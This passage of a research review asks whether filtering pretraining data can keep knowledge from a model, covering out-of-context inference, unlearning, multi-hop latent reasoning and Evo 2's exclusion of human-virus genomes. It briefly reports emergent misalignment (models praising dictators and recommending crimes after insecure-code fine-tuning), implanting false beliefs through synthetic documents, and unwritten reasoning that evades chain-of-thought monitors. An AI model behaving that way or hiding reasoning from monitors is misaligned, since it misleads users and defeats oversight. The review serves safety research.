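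Composition is closer to what reconstructing a whole subject would require, because a subject consists of many connected facts. The models did poorly at it. They beat the baseline by only 6 points when they had to feed the output of one hidden function into another, and by 20 when they had to add or subtract the outputs of two. The team had made these tasks easier by training the models on the same exercise with eight other functions and by testing only inputs between −15 and 14. No other test in the study used a form of question that the models had been trained on.

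In the parity task, the model has to infer the values of eight hidden variables, each 0 or 1. Each document states only whether the sum of four to six of them is odd or even, which usually isn't enough to determine any one variable. The model therefore has to find values that fit many documents at once. GPT-3.5 assigned the correct values an average probability of 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

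In all these tasks the hidden value has a name, such as "City 50337" or "KLS", to which the model can attach what it learns. The mixture task has no such name. Each document applies one of two rules to three numbers, and nothing identifies the rule or indicates that there are two. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but without a name for the hidden structure, it could hardly describe it. It did badly when it had to pick the two rules from a list of five, though still better than the baseline. Even that result was helped by opening each question with a training prompt whose answers the team had blanked out.

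### The same documents in the prompt

The fine-tuned models probably inferred the unstated fact during training, rather than memorising the documents and working out the answer only when asked. To check this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the documents directly into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not trained on them. It essentially failed on cities, coins and parities, and did worse than the fine-tuned models on the two function tasks. Going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference. If a model could not find the answer with the documents in its prompt, a fine-tuned model is unlikely to have found it by recalling them just before it replied.

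The comparison favored the fine-tuned models. They had seen thousands of relevant documents, and the team chose tasks that suited fine-tuning. The team also did not let the prompted model reason in writing about the documents in its prompt. A current model allowed to write out its calculations could probably identify Paris from a few distances. The result is evidence about where the inference happened in GPT-3.5, but it does not establish that training beats prompting in general.

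GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave both models. On coins, mixtures and parities, the two models did equally well on the training task itself, so GPT-4's advantage was in using what it had learned to answer a different kind of question. This is the main reason to expect the ability to grow with scale, but it is a weak one, because OpenAI had not disclosed how the two models differed in design or how its fine-tuning service handled them. When the team repeated the parity task on two sizes of Meta's open-weight Llama 3, the 8-billion-parameter model did better than the 70-billion-parameter model on direct questions about the hidden values, but worse on some of the questions that required using them.

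### How training can store a value that no document states

It may seem strange that a model trained to predict distances should learn the name of a city, but ordinary gradient training offers a fairly simple route. Suppose that training can change only one thing, a vector $v$ that the model adds to its internal activation $h$ whenever it reads "City 50337". If $L_i$ is the prediction error on document $i$ and $\eta$ is the size of each training step, the total change in $v$ is roughly

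$$\Delta v \approx -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_v L_i(h + v).$$

Each document pushes $v$ towards every place at the right distance from one known city, and these places form a circle on the map. The circles differ but all pass near Paris, so pushes towards Paris add up while the others tend to cancel. The model could also reduce its errors by memorising each distance separately, but that would take hundreds of adjustments, compared with one for treating the code as another name for Paris.

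Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that something like this happens in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They repeated the city and function tasks. They also trained the model to choose consistently between risky and safe options without labelling them, then tested whether it could identify its own attitude to risk. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, in a single layer. The adapter added nearly the same vector, apart from differences in size and sign, whatever the model was reading, including an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The researchers then trained one vector directly, without the adapter, and this worked about as well or better on the city, function and risk tasks.

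For the model trained to play safe, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious", "lowering", and words for "reduce" in several other languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has an internal representation of caution, or of Tokyo, and can already use it to answer questions, so fine-tuning only has to find a vector that activates the representation. That would explain how a model fine-tuned only on distances and directions can answer questions about food, since it had already learned the connection between France and boeuf bourguignon in pretraining.

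This account is incomplete. The vectors for cities and functions did not correspond to any recognisable words, and repeated runs produced different vectors. They also bore little resemblance to the obvious candidate, the activation for "London" minus the activation for the code that stands for London. Another result is harder to reconcile with the GPT-3.5 findings. With adapters in every layer, Gemma almost completely failed the city and function tests, though it succeeded with an adapter in a single layer. The team suspects that a single layer works better because it leaves less room to overfit the training set. Pretraining adjusts every weight in the model, so it also leaves plenty of room for memorising.

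Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, studied this question theoretically. Their model learns which city each of a group of invented people lives in and which language some of them speak, then has to supply the language for the rest. A very small, one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) can learn to do this if its "output" and "value" weight matrices are separate, but not if the researchers merge them into one, even though the merged version can represent the same solution. This is because, with separate matrices, gradient descent tends towards solutions in which their product has a small nuclear norm, a measure that is low when a few shared patterns account for most of the matrix. Reusing one pattern for everyone who lives in Paris gives a lower norm than storing each person's language separately.

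This mechanism has no check on whether the shared pattern is true. Huang and colleagues trained five open-weight models on invented links, such as one between the country where people live and the programming language they use. A handful of examples was enough for the models to extend these links to new people, in some cases almost as readily as the real link between city and language. A model that fills a gap from indirect evidence may therefore be relying on a coincidence, and its answer may look no different from a sound inference.

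### What later experiments add

GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 are several generations old, so the 2024 scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Later studies have mostly tested somewhat stronger models on new kinds of inference, and the results are still mixed.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested inference in the reverse direction, called abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots: Pangolin, which always answers in German; Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of their replies. The researchers then filled the prompt with replies in one chatbot's style, as though the model had written them, and asked the model its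 name.

GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49 per cent of the time with no replies to go on, and at least 84 per cent of the time after one or more German replies, so the replies had a good deal less effect than the 84 per cent figure alone suggests. It could not identify the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini identified none. In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages to use more words beginning with vowels. A model already trained on the descriptions needed four stages to reach the level that a model without that training reached in seven, which suggests that the description of Axolotl helped. The training data in both experiments stated the facts about the chatbots openly, so the model had no withheld fact to reconstruct and only had to infer which description applied.

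A larger body of work concerns models that learn something broad from narrow data. In "emergent misalignment", a model fine-tuned on some 6,000 examples of insecure code starts to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. Most of the effect disappears if researchers present the same code as material for a security course, so the model seems to pick up an unstated intention behind the examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this to a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to a model with no such training produced rates of up to 45.4 per cent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations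 before fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. Both results fit the account from Gemma, in which narrow training mostly activates something already in the model.

A change in behaviour doesn't prove that the model made the intended inference. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, to support sports teams from the American South and another to support teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies shifted on many political questions, but in much the same way. For instance, both became more supportive of the right to bear arms. If Terry had trained only the southern copy and asked only about guns, the hypothesis would have looked correct. Terry suggests that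 the training may simply have taught the models to voice opinions, or made them less coherent.

Some studies use data other than tidy tables of numbers. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes 20 models, each fine-tuned on conversations full of hints about a secret word that never appears in the training data. The hints are in ordinary language and draw on etymology and common associations, but the secret words are everyday English nouns, and another language model generated the hints for this purpose. In *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025), models that process images could combine separate pieces of a picture, but most performed near chance on the harder sets of food and animal pictures when the pieces were very small.

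No one appears to have run the experiment that would bear most directly on filtering. It would remove every statement of a particular fact from a pretraining collection, leave the indirect evidence in place, train a model from scratch and ask it for the fact. All four studies that Evans lists under "connecting the dots" in the 2026 reading list instead fine-tune a model that has already been trained. It also seems that no one has published a version of the test that uses realistic scientific text. The closest study is *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which retrained models after removing indirect evidence for grammatical patterns rather than for facts about the world.

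### From a disguised city to a withheld subject

Treutlein and colleagues doubted that their results would carry over to hazardous subjects. They note that real training data is mixed and that much of it is irrelevant to any given fact. In their experiments, every document was relevant and they trained the models only on the answers, so almost all of the training signal came from words that depended on $z$.

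A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Without knowing the city, a model might have to spread its bets over about 180 possible values for a rounded distance. If it knows the city, only about five remain. Learning $z$ therefore saves it about five bits of prediction error on each distance:

$$\log_2\frac{180}{5} \approx 5.2 \text{ bits}.$$

In the museum example, by comparison, a model that knows about the Monday closing can narrow the day of a visit from seven days of the week to six. This saves $\log_2(7/6) \approx 0.22$ bits, once, in a diary that might take a thousand bits or more to predict. Even a few thousand such diaries have only a weak effect on a model in training, among many stronger influences. Larger models with longer training probably do pick up fainter regularities, so this obstacle may shrink.

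The name "City 50337" also appears in every relevant document, which helps the model connect the evidence. But indirect evidence about a withheld mechanism might be spread across papers that use different terms, with nothing to show that they concern the same thing. The mixture task is closer to this situation, and it is one of the tasks on which GPT-3.5 did worst.

The most serious gap, in my reading of the evidence's own logic, is that these models were never ignorant of the answer.

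GPT-3.5 had read a great deal about Paris, and only the link between Paris and a code number was missing. If fine-tuning works by activating a representation the model already has, it is unclear what it could activate in a model that was never exposed to the dangerous knowledge, since its makers tried to keep that representation from forming. A fairer test would remove Paris from the pretraining data and then measure what the model could work out about a large city in northern France. The Ankara result suggests this could be difficult, because the model chose a more famous city even though it had certainly read about Ankara.

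The success with x + 883 suggests the opposite. GPT-3.5 had probably been trained on few examples of that rule, but it had already learned addition and the number 883, and fine-tuning combined them. A withheld fact may likewise be a new combination of familiar parts. How well a model can combine them depends on how many parts there are and how they fit together, and the weak results on composition suggest that GPT-3.5 had only a limited ability to do this.

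The toy tasks may also understate the danger. Treutlein and colleagues point out that pretraining data is much more diverse than their documents, which could help a model combine scattered hints. Their parity models were trained on thousands of documents whose only answers were 0 and 1. The models then often replied with a number when the question called for "True" or "False", so they may have learned more than they could express. More varied evidence would be less likely to tie the knowledge to a single format. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a related objection by Minder and colleagues, who argue that training on narrow data is an unrealistic proxy for full training and recommend mixing in ordinary text.

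The artificial style of the documents may matter less than their content. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied how to implant false facts in a model by fine-tuning it on invented documents. Making the documents more realistic did little to implant a fact more firmly. Consistency between documents and direct reinforcement of the fact mattered much more. A good filter removes direct reinforcement, and scattered scientific evidence is seldom consistent.

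## Combining known facts to recover a missing one

GPT-3.5 had to pool thousands of hints to identify a disguised city. A withheld fact is easier to recover when the remaining documents state everything needed to deduce it. For example, the fact that a museum closes on Mondays could be deduced from documents saying that the city runs the museum and that all city-run museums close on Mondays.

Most research on this problem concerns unlearning, which means erasing a fact from a trained model. Erasure achieves little if the model still knows other facts that imply the erased one. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) precisely defines what successful erasure would require.

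### What follows from the remaining facts

Wu and colleagues write each fact as a triple, so (Camila, husband, Xavier) means that Camila's husband is Xavier. Let $K$ be the set of facts a model knows and $R$ a set of rules for deducing facts from other facts. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ is the smallest set that contains $K$ and to which the rules can add nothing new. Suppose a method for erasing a target fact $k$ removes the set of facts $U$ from the model. The method *deeply unlearns* $k$ if

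$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R),$$

which means that the target does not follow from the facts that remain. If the method removes $k$ but leaves it deducible, the unlearning is only superficial.

The following example extends one from the paper. The target is the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt, and the model also knows five other facts:

| Label | Fact |
|---|---|
| T (target) | Camila's child is Wyatt |
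| 1 | Camila's husband is Xavier |
| 2 | Wyatt's father is Xavier |
| 3 | Camila's child is Nora |
| 4 | Wyatt's sister is Nora |
| 5 | Nora's mother is Camila |

There are three rules:

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

$$(X, \text{child}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{sister}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

$$(Y, \text{mother}, X) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

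Facts 1 and 2 imply T by the husband-and-father rule, and facts 3 and 4 imply it by the sister rule. Erasing T alone leaves both ways to deduce it. To block them, a method must also remove one fact from each pair. Removing fact 3 doesn't block the second deduction, because fact 5 implies fact 3 by the mother rule. The smallest set of facts to remove is therefore T, fact 4, and either fact 1 or fact 2.

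Removing T and facts 1, 3 and 5 would also work. That set is larger, but Wu and colleagues would still call it "minimal", because putting any of its members back makes T deducible again. A target can have many minimal sets. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, their search found between 6 and 17 such sets.

A deduction is only as reliable as its rules. The husband-and-father rule comes from the paper, and it gives the wrong answer for stepchildren.

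### Erasing one fact and keeping the rest

To test existing unlearning methods, Wu and colleagues invented a network of 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models, ranging from 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters, on these facts, then applied four unlearning methods to 55 target facts, one at a time. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting the target.

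The researchers measured *recall*, the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gave the highest share. They also measured *accuracy*, the share of facts outside that set that the model retained. No method reached 80 per cent on both measures on any model. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which retained 77 per cent of the other facts when recall was at least 80 per cent. Gradient ascent could erase a target fact alone with little damage, but deep unlearning can require removing more than ten facts for a single target.

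Even 80 per cent recall may not be enough. In the family above, a method that removed only T and fact 1 would have a recall of 67 per cent, and T would still follow from facts 3 and 4. If a method leaves any member of a minimal set in place, the target can by definition still be deduced, unless the method also removes some other fact that the deduction needs.

Wu and colleagues checked which facts each model still knew and then applied the rules to those facts themselves, so their results do not show whether a model would make the deduction. They were concerned about an adversary who extracts the supporting facts from a model and then deduces the target.

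### Asking about erased facts indirectly

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied six unlearning methods to three open-weight models, using real-world facts and the Harry Potter books, and asked the models indirect questions with six logical structures. For example, they asked on which continent Louis Joseph, a French citizen, held citizenship, without mentioning France. Other questions required the model to rule out the alternatives or to reason backwards from a consequence that turned out to be false.

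The table shows how much of its original accuracy Llama 3.1 8B lost on four kinds of question. A higher figure means the model appears to have forgotten more.

| Unlearning method | Direct | Chain of two facts | Elimination | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
| Negative preference optimisation (treats the old answers as bad examples) | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
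| Task vector (subtracts the weight changes that encode the facts) | 59.0% | 63.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
| Representation misdirection (disrupts the model's internal representations) | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% |

A developer who asked only direct questions after gradient ascent would have overestimated how much the model had forgotten. But indirect questions don't always expose more of what remains, since the same model did worse on chains than on direct questions. The measure also doesn't correct for guessing, and "Europe" is an easy guess when the question is about someone with a French name.

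The Louis Joseph question uses the erased fact, his French citizenship, as a step towards another answer. A model that answers correctly probably still has that fact somewhere in its weights, or has found a shortcut. These questions therefore do not test whether a model can deduce an erased fact from other facts.

### Cutting the supporting facts

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which supporting facts to erase. The method treats each fact as a link between two people or things. In the example, one route from Camila to Wyatt runs through Xavier and another through Nora, and the method has to break both.

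The method first asks the model about Camila, then about everyone it mentions, and so on, until some routes reach Wyatt. It also reads names from the model's internal activity that don't appear in its answers. Another language model then judges whether the facts along each route really imply the target. Finally, the method finds a *minimum cut*, the cheapest set of links that breaks every route. The cost of removing a fact $t$ is the model's confidence $u(t)$ that it is true:

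$$C^{*} = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t), \qquad \text{where } C \text{ breaks every route.}$$

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 in fact 1, 0.6 in fact 2, 0.3 in each of facts 3 and 5, and 0.8 in fact 4. The minimum cut breaks every route by removing the set of facts with the lowest total confidence. It removes fact 2 to break the route through Xavier. To break the route through Nora, it removes facts 3 and 5, which both link Camila and Nora, because their confidence totals 0.6, compared with 0.8 for fact 4. The cut therefore removes one more fact than necessary to preserve those in which the model has the most confidence.

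The researchers tested this on 100 facts about Harry Potter characters, such as Ron and Ginny Weasley being siblings. These are their results with negative preference optimisation. Both measures run from 0 to 1:

| What they erased | Supporting routes weakened, Qwen3.5-27B | Nearby facts unaffected, Qwen3.5-27B | Supporting routes weakened, Gemma 4 31B | Nearby facts unaffected, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
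| Targets only | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Erasing every supporting fact damaged Gemma so badly that it scored zero on a general reasoning test. The minimum cut avoided this damage but left many routes usable. In Qwen, erasing the targets alone had already weakened most routes, perhaps because the erasure damaged related facts or some targets supported others.

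The search also missed many routes. It found 1,376 usable ones in Gemma, compared with 2,794 in a reference graph built from the books. The method became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the average score for weakened routes fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, and a hazardous subject would involve many more facts than that.

### Erased facts and facts never learned

All three studies concern models that learned a fact and then went through training meant to erase it, and only some of the conclusions apply to a model that was never exposed to the fact.

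Deductive closure applies to both. If a filter removes every statement that Camila's child is Wyatt but leaves facts 1 and 2, the target still follows from the training data. Removing supporting facts also has a drawback in both cases, because a fact that helps imply something dangerous may be useful and harmless in itself. Blocking every way of inferring a whole subject could require removing a lot of ordinary science.

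Scores from models that had a fact erased do not carry over to models that never saw it. When an erased fact reappears in an answer, the erasure was most likely incomplete, and a never-exposed model should have no trace of the fact to recover. Gradient ascent can also corrupt nearby facts because it changes weights that the model uses for other things, whereas a model trained on filtered data loses only what was in the removed documents.

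The definition is also hard to apply to a real subject. Wu and colleagues had a complete list of facts and rules because they invented the family, but no such list exists for biology. A developer could search for supporting facts in the unfiltered twin, as Wang, Niu and colleagues did in their models, but would probably miss some.

### Knowing two facts without combining them

Language models often miss many of the conclusions that follow logically from what they know, at least when they have to answer without writing out any steps.

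Models can fail even when the deduction needs only one fact. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Naming the celebrity requires the step from fact 5, "Nora's mother is Camila", to fact 3, "Camila's child is Nora". When the researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts in one direction, the models showed no sign of having learned the reverse, although models can easily make the same deduction when the fact is in the prompt.

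Combining two facts can be just as hard. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on facts about invented people. One fact might be a person's birth year, and another that a second person was born in the same year. When asked for the second person's birth year, the model was right 5 per cent of the time, the same as guessing among the 20 possible years. It was right every time when both facts were in the prompt. Across six such tasks, it scored within three percentage points of chance when it had learned the facts in training, and between 85 and 100 per cent when they were in the prompt. Putting the related facts next to each other in the training text made almost no difference.

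*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) reports the same result with other models. After fine-tuning on invented facts, the models could recall each fact perfectly but scored at chance when they had to combine two without writing out intermediate steps.

Models do better at combining real facts from pretraining, but only for some kinds of question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang et al., 2025) excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. The best models combined two facts 80 per cent of the time when the link was a country, but only 5 per cent when it was a year.

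Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a likely reason for such failures in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial facts and on worked combinations of some of those facts. The models learned to answer new two-step questions, but only if the fact needed for the second step had already been used as the second step of a worked combination in training. If the models had seen that fact only by itself, their accuracy stayed near chance, even though they could recall the fact.

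Suppose a model has to name the job of Wyatt's father. Its early layers identify the father as Xavier, so its later layers have to find Xavier's job. But if the model saw Xavier's job only as a separate fact in training, it learned to look up the job in its early layers and to use its later layers only to turn the result into an answer. By the time the model has identified Xavier, it is past the layers that could find his job. Researchers largely solved this by running the same layers twice, so that the model could use its early layers again for the second lookup.

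This experiment most closely matches the situation of a model that never saw the withheld knowledge. A filter that removes the documents in which experts combine certain facts may leave those facts only as separate statements. In real training data, though, the same facts would probably also appear in combinations on other subjects, which might give the model enough practice at combining them.

Longer chains are harder still. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained from scratch can learn to follow chains of two, three or four facts. However, the training data they need grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and the number of layers they need grows linearly.

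### How many facts recent models can combine

Newer commercial models are much better at this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested them with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The facts are common knowledge, but hardly anyone would have written down the connection. The models had to answer immediately. A model that always gave the most common answer would have scored below 5 per cent.

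| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four hops. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts in which the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the answer but give the model more computation before it replies. Without the added numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 per cent on two hops and 18 per cent on three. Google provides no way to turn off Gemini's written reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and put the chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10 per cent.

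Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy drops more sharply at four hops than it would if errors simply accumulated. If the model made each connection correctly 60 per cent of the time, it would get $0.6^2 = 36$ per cent of three-hop questions right, close to the 34 per cent that Greenblatt found, and $0.6^3 \approx 22$ per cent of four-hop questions. It actually scored near chance on four-hop questions, which suggests a limit on how many lookups it can make in sequence, although those questions may also have been harder in other ways.

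OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has moved that limit. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times. In one set of prompts, the model had to identify the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. When the prompt named the city, Belgrade, Astra was always right and Sol was right 30 per cent of the time. When the model had to work out the city from its position on the Danube, Astra scored 70 per cent and Sol scored zero. When it first had to identify the river from Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score fell to 20 per cent.

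Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, but Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen their answers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment that the set of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning "is greatly expanded". Subramani suspects that the main reason is Astra's looped design, which passes information through the same layers more than once, much like the fix that worked in the small transformers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that unwritten reasoning improves as pretraining makes models better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also help.

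These results weaken the argument that a model never exposed to dangerous knowledge is safe because it cannot combine the facts it knows. When Gemini 3 Pro connects Tesla's age to an element, it produces an answer that was probably never in its training data. But the question specifies which facts to look up and in what order, which someone trying to recover a withheld fact may not know.

The artificial questions may also be harder than real ones because the facts they combine are less closely related. A reader of Greenblatt's post asked whether a model would ever need to combine facts it had not already seen together in some other context. Greenblatt replied that the information needed for sabotage, the danger under discussion, would be much more closely associated than the facts in the test. The same is probably true of facts within one branch of science, which would make them easier to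 combine. Writing out the steps also makes a large difference. When Claude Opus 4.5 could write them out, it answered 96.8 per cent of Greenblatt's questions correctly.

### Facts that no deduction can supply

Better reasoning helps only if the missing fact follows from something the model knows. Hu and colleagues give the example of two people who were each born in the same year as a third. One can deduce that the two share a birth year, but working out which year requires at least one actual date.

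The definition of deductive closure makes this precise. None of the 48 rules that Wu and colleagues use has a birth year as its conclusion. If no rule in $R$ concludes anything about a relation $r$, then the closure contains only the facts about $r$ that were already in $K$:

$$(x, r, y) \in \Omega(K, R) \iff (x, r, y) \in K.$$

Such a fact is arbitrary relative to those rules, so once a filter has removed every statement of it, there are no supporting facts left to find and cut. Measured values are often like this. Someone may have had to melt a particular alloy to find its melting point, and a model that has never seen the result can't work out the exact figure by combining facts about other things.

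Whether a fact is arbitrary depends on the rules and other facts available. If we added the rule that twins share a birth year, one twin's birth year could be derived from the other's. Similarly, a physicist might calculate a property that an earlier generation had to measure. A model may also be able to estimate a value that it can't deduce. In the invented family, a child's birth year depends on the mother's, so someone who knows the mother's could narrow down the child's. Whether such an estimate is useful depends on the purpose. A model can also infer a value from many noisy traces of it, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did with the coin flips, but only if the training data contains those traces.

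Most technical subjects contain some knowledge that can be deduced and some that has to be found by experiment. Why a process works may follow from general science, while the quantities that make it work in practice may be known only because someone tried many alternatives. A model never trained on the subject could therefore reconstruct the explanation and still lack the quantities.

To withhold a fact, a filter must also catch any statement that links it to something the model knows. Hu and colleagues give the example of Stephen Hawking's birth year. A filter could remove every mention of 1942 from documents about Hawking, but a single remark that he was born in the same year as Joe Biden would let the model work out the year.

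## Biology and chemistry models that generalise to withheld cases

People may be able to estimate a value from a pattern even if nobody can deduce it. Propanol boils at about 97°C, and pentanol, which has two more carbon atoms, boils at about 138°C. Someone who had never seen the boiling point of butanol, the alcohol between them, could estimate it to within a degree by taking the midpoint. The pattern is much less useful outside the series. Water is structurally like an alcohol with no carbon atoms, but extending the trend to it predicts a boiling point of roughly 50°C instead of 100°C.

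Models trained on proteins, DNA or molecules learn patterns of this kind. A language model that has read nothing about a person's birth year usually has no pattern to infer it from. But if a developer withholds one protein, a model may still learn the rule from thousands of others that fold according to the same physics. How well it handles the withheld protein depends on whether the case falls within the range of what it learned, like butanol, or outside it, like water.

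### Unseen but familiar

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. During training, a typical protein language model has to fill in amino acids that the training program has hidden. Nobody tells it what any protein does, but evolution has mostly eliminated proteins that don't work, so the model learns which combinations living things tolerate. Researchers can then estimate the effect of a mutation at position $i$ by comparing the probability that the model gives to the new amino acid $b$ with the probability it gives to the original $a$:

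$$s = \log p(x_i = b \mid \text{rest of protein}) - \log p(x_i = a \mid \text{rest of protein}).$$

A very negative score suggests that the mutation is harmful. The model can produce this score without training on mutation experiments, even for a protein that was not in its training data.

Such scores tend to be poor when the model finds the whole protein strange. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, measured strangeness by perplexity. If the model has to fill in $n$ hidden amino acids, its perplexity is

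$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid \text{visible amino acids})\right).$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of amino acids the model is choosing between at each position, so a model that guessed evenly among all 20 would score 20. For one model with 600 million parameters, the median was 3.2 for proteins from cellular organisms and 15.3 for viral proteins, although its training data included viruses. The median was 5.3 for 1,723 cellular proteins that a curated database released only after the model was finished.

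The model therefore performed far better on new proteins of a kind common in its training data than on viral proteins, which were in the data but outnumbered 119 to one by cellular proteins. Some of the new proteins probably had close relatives in the training data. But a filter aimed at one group of proteins may also leave close relatives in the data, so the absence of a particular sequence is weak evidence of how well a model can handle it.

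### The viruses left out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is the best-known case of developers trying to withhold part of biology from a model. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released it with collaborators in February 2025. Evo 2 reads DNA and predicts the next base, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion bases from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Anyone can download it.

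In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi. They did not want an open model to spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria.

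The Evo 2 team then checked whether the exclusion had worked. The model had high perplexity on the genomes of eukaryotic viruses. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, whereas for bacterial and human proteins it was competitive with the best models of its type. When the team tried to make it generate proteins from human viruses, the results were "effectively random".

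These tests are good evidence of what Evo 2 produces in ordinary use. They don't show how much of the weakness came from the exclusion, because the developers did not train a comparison model without it, and viral proteins are hard even for models trained on them.

It is also hard to say exactly what the model never saw, because its training data still contained nearly 7 trillion bases from eukaryotic genomes. Animal genomes carry the remains of ancient viral infections. They also contain retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that use an enzyme to copy themselves. Bigot and colleagues point out that retroviruses have this enzyme too. A developer could call this material leakage or adjacent data, depending on how they defined the target. No filter could remove all of it without damaging the genomes the model was meant to learn.

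### What BioRiskEval found inside the model

A model's output may not reveal everything that its internal activations contain. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, looked at both in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Their set of tests, BioRiskEval, covers three abilities:

- *Sequence modelling*: how predictable the model finds the genomes of viruses that infect humans.
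- *Mutation effects*: how well the model ranks mutations in viral proteins, compared with the rankings from 16 sets of laboratory measurements.
- *Virulence*: how well information from the model predicts the severity of different influenza strains in mice, using 369 published records.

Evo 2's probability scores had an average correlation of 0.034 with the measured effects of mutations, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relationship. This agrees with the developers' result. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the measured effects from Evo 2's internal activations. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not deliberately trained on DNA, to see how well a probe could do without a biology model.

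| Property | Labelled examples used to fit the probe | Examples in the test | Filtered Evo 2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation effects | 5,600 | 148,505 | 0.159 | about 0.10 |
| Virulence | 37 | 332 | 0.46 | about 0.26 |

The Llama figures follow from the paper's statement that Evo 2 did 52.8 per cent better on mutations and 77 per cent better on virulence. The two rows use different kinds of correlation, so they can't be compared.

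The probe on mutation effects did about as well as ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data. Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge in pretraining despite the filter. The match with ESM-2 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Wei and colleagues scored ESM-2 by its own probabilities, without a probe or labelled mutations, while the Evo 2 probe was trained on thousands of labelled mutations. ESM-2 is also a different kind of model and performs fairly poorly on viruses. Nobody knows how well a probe on an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

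### How much of the answer comes from the probe

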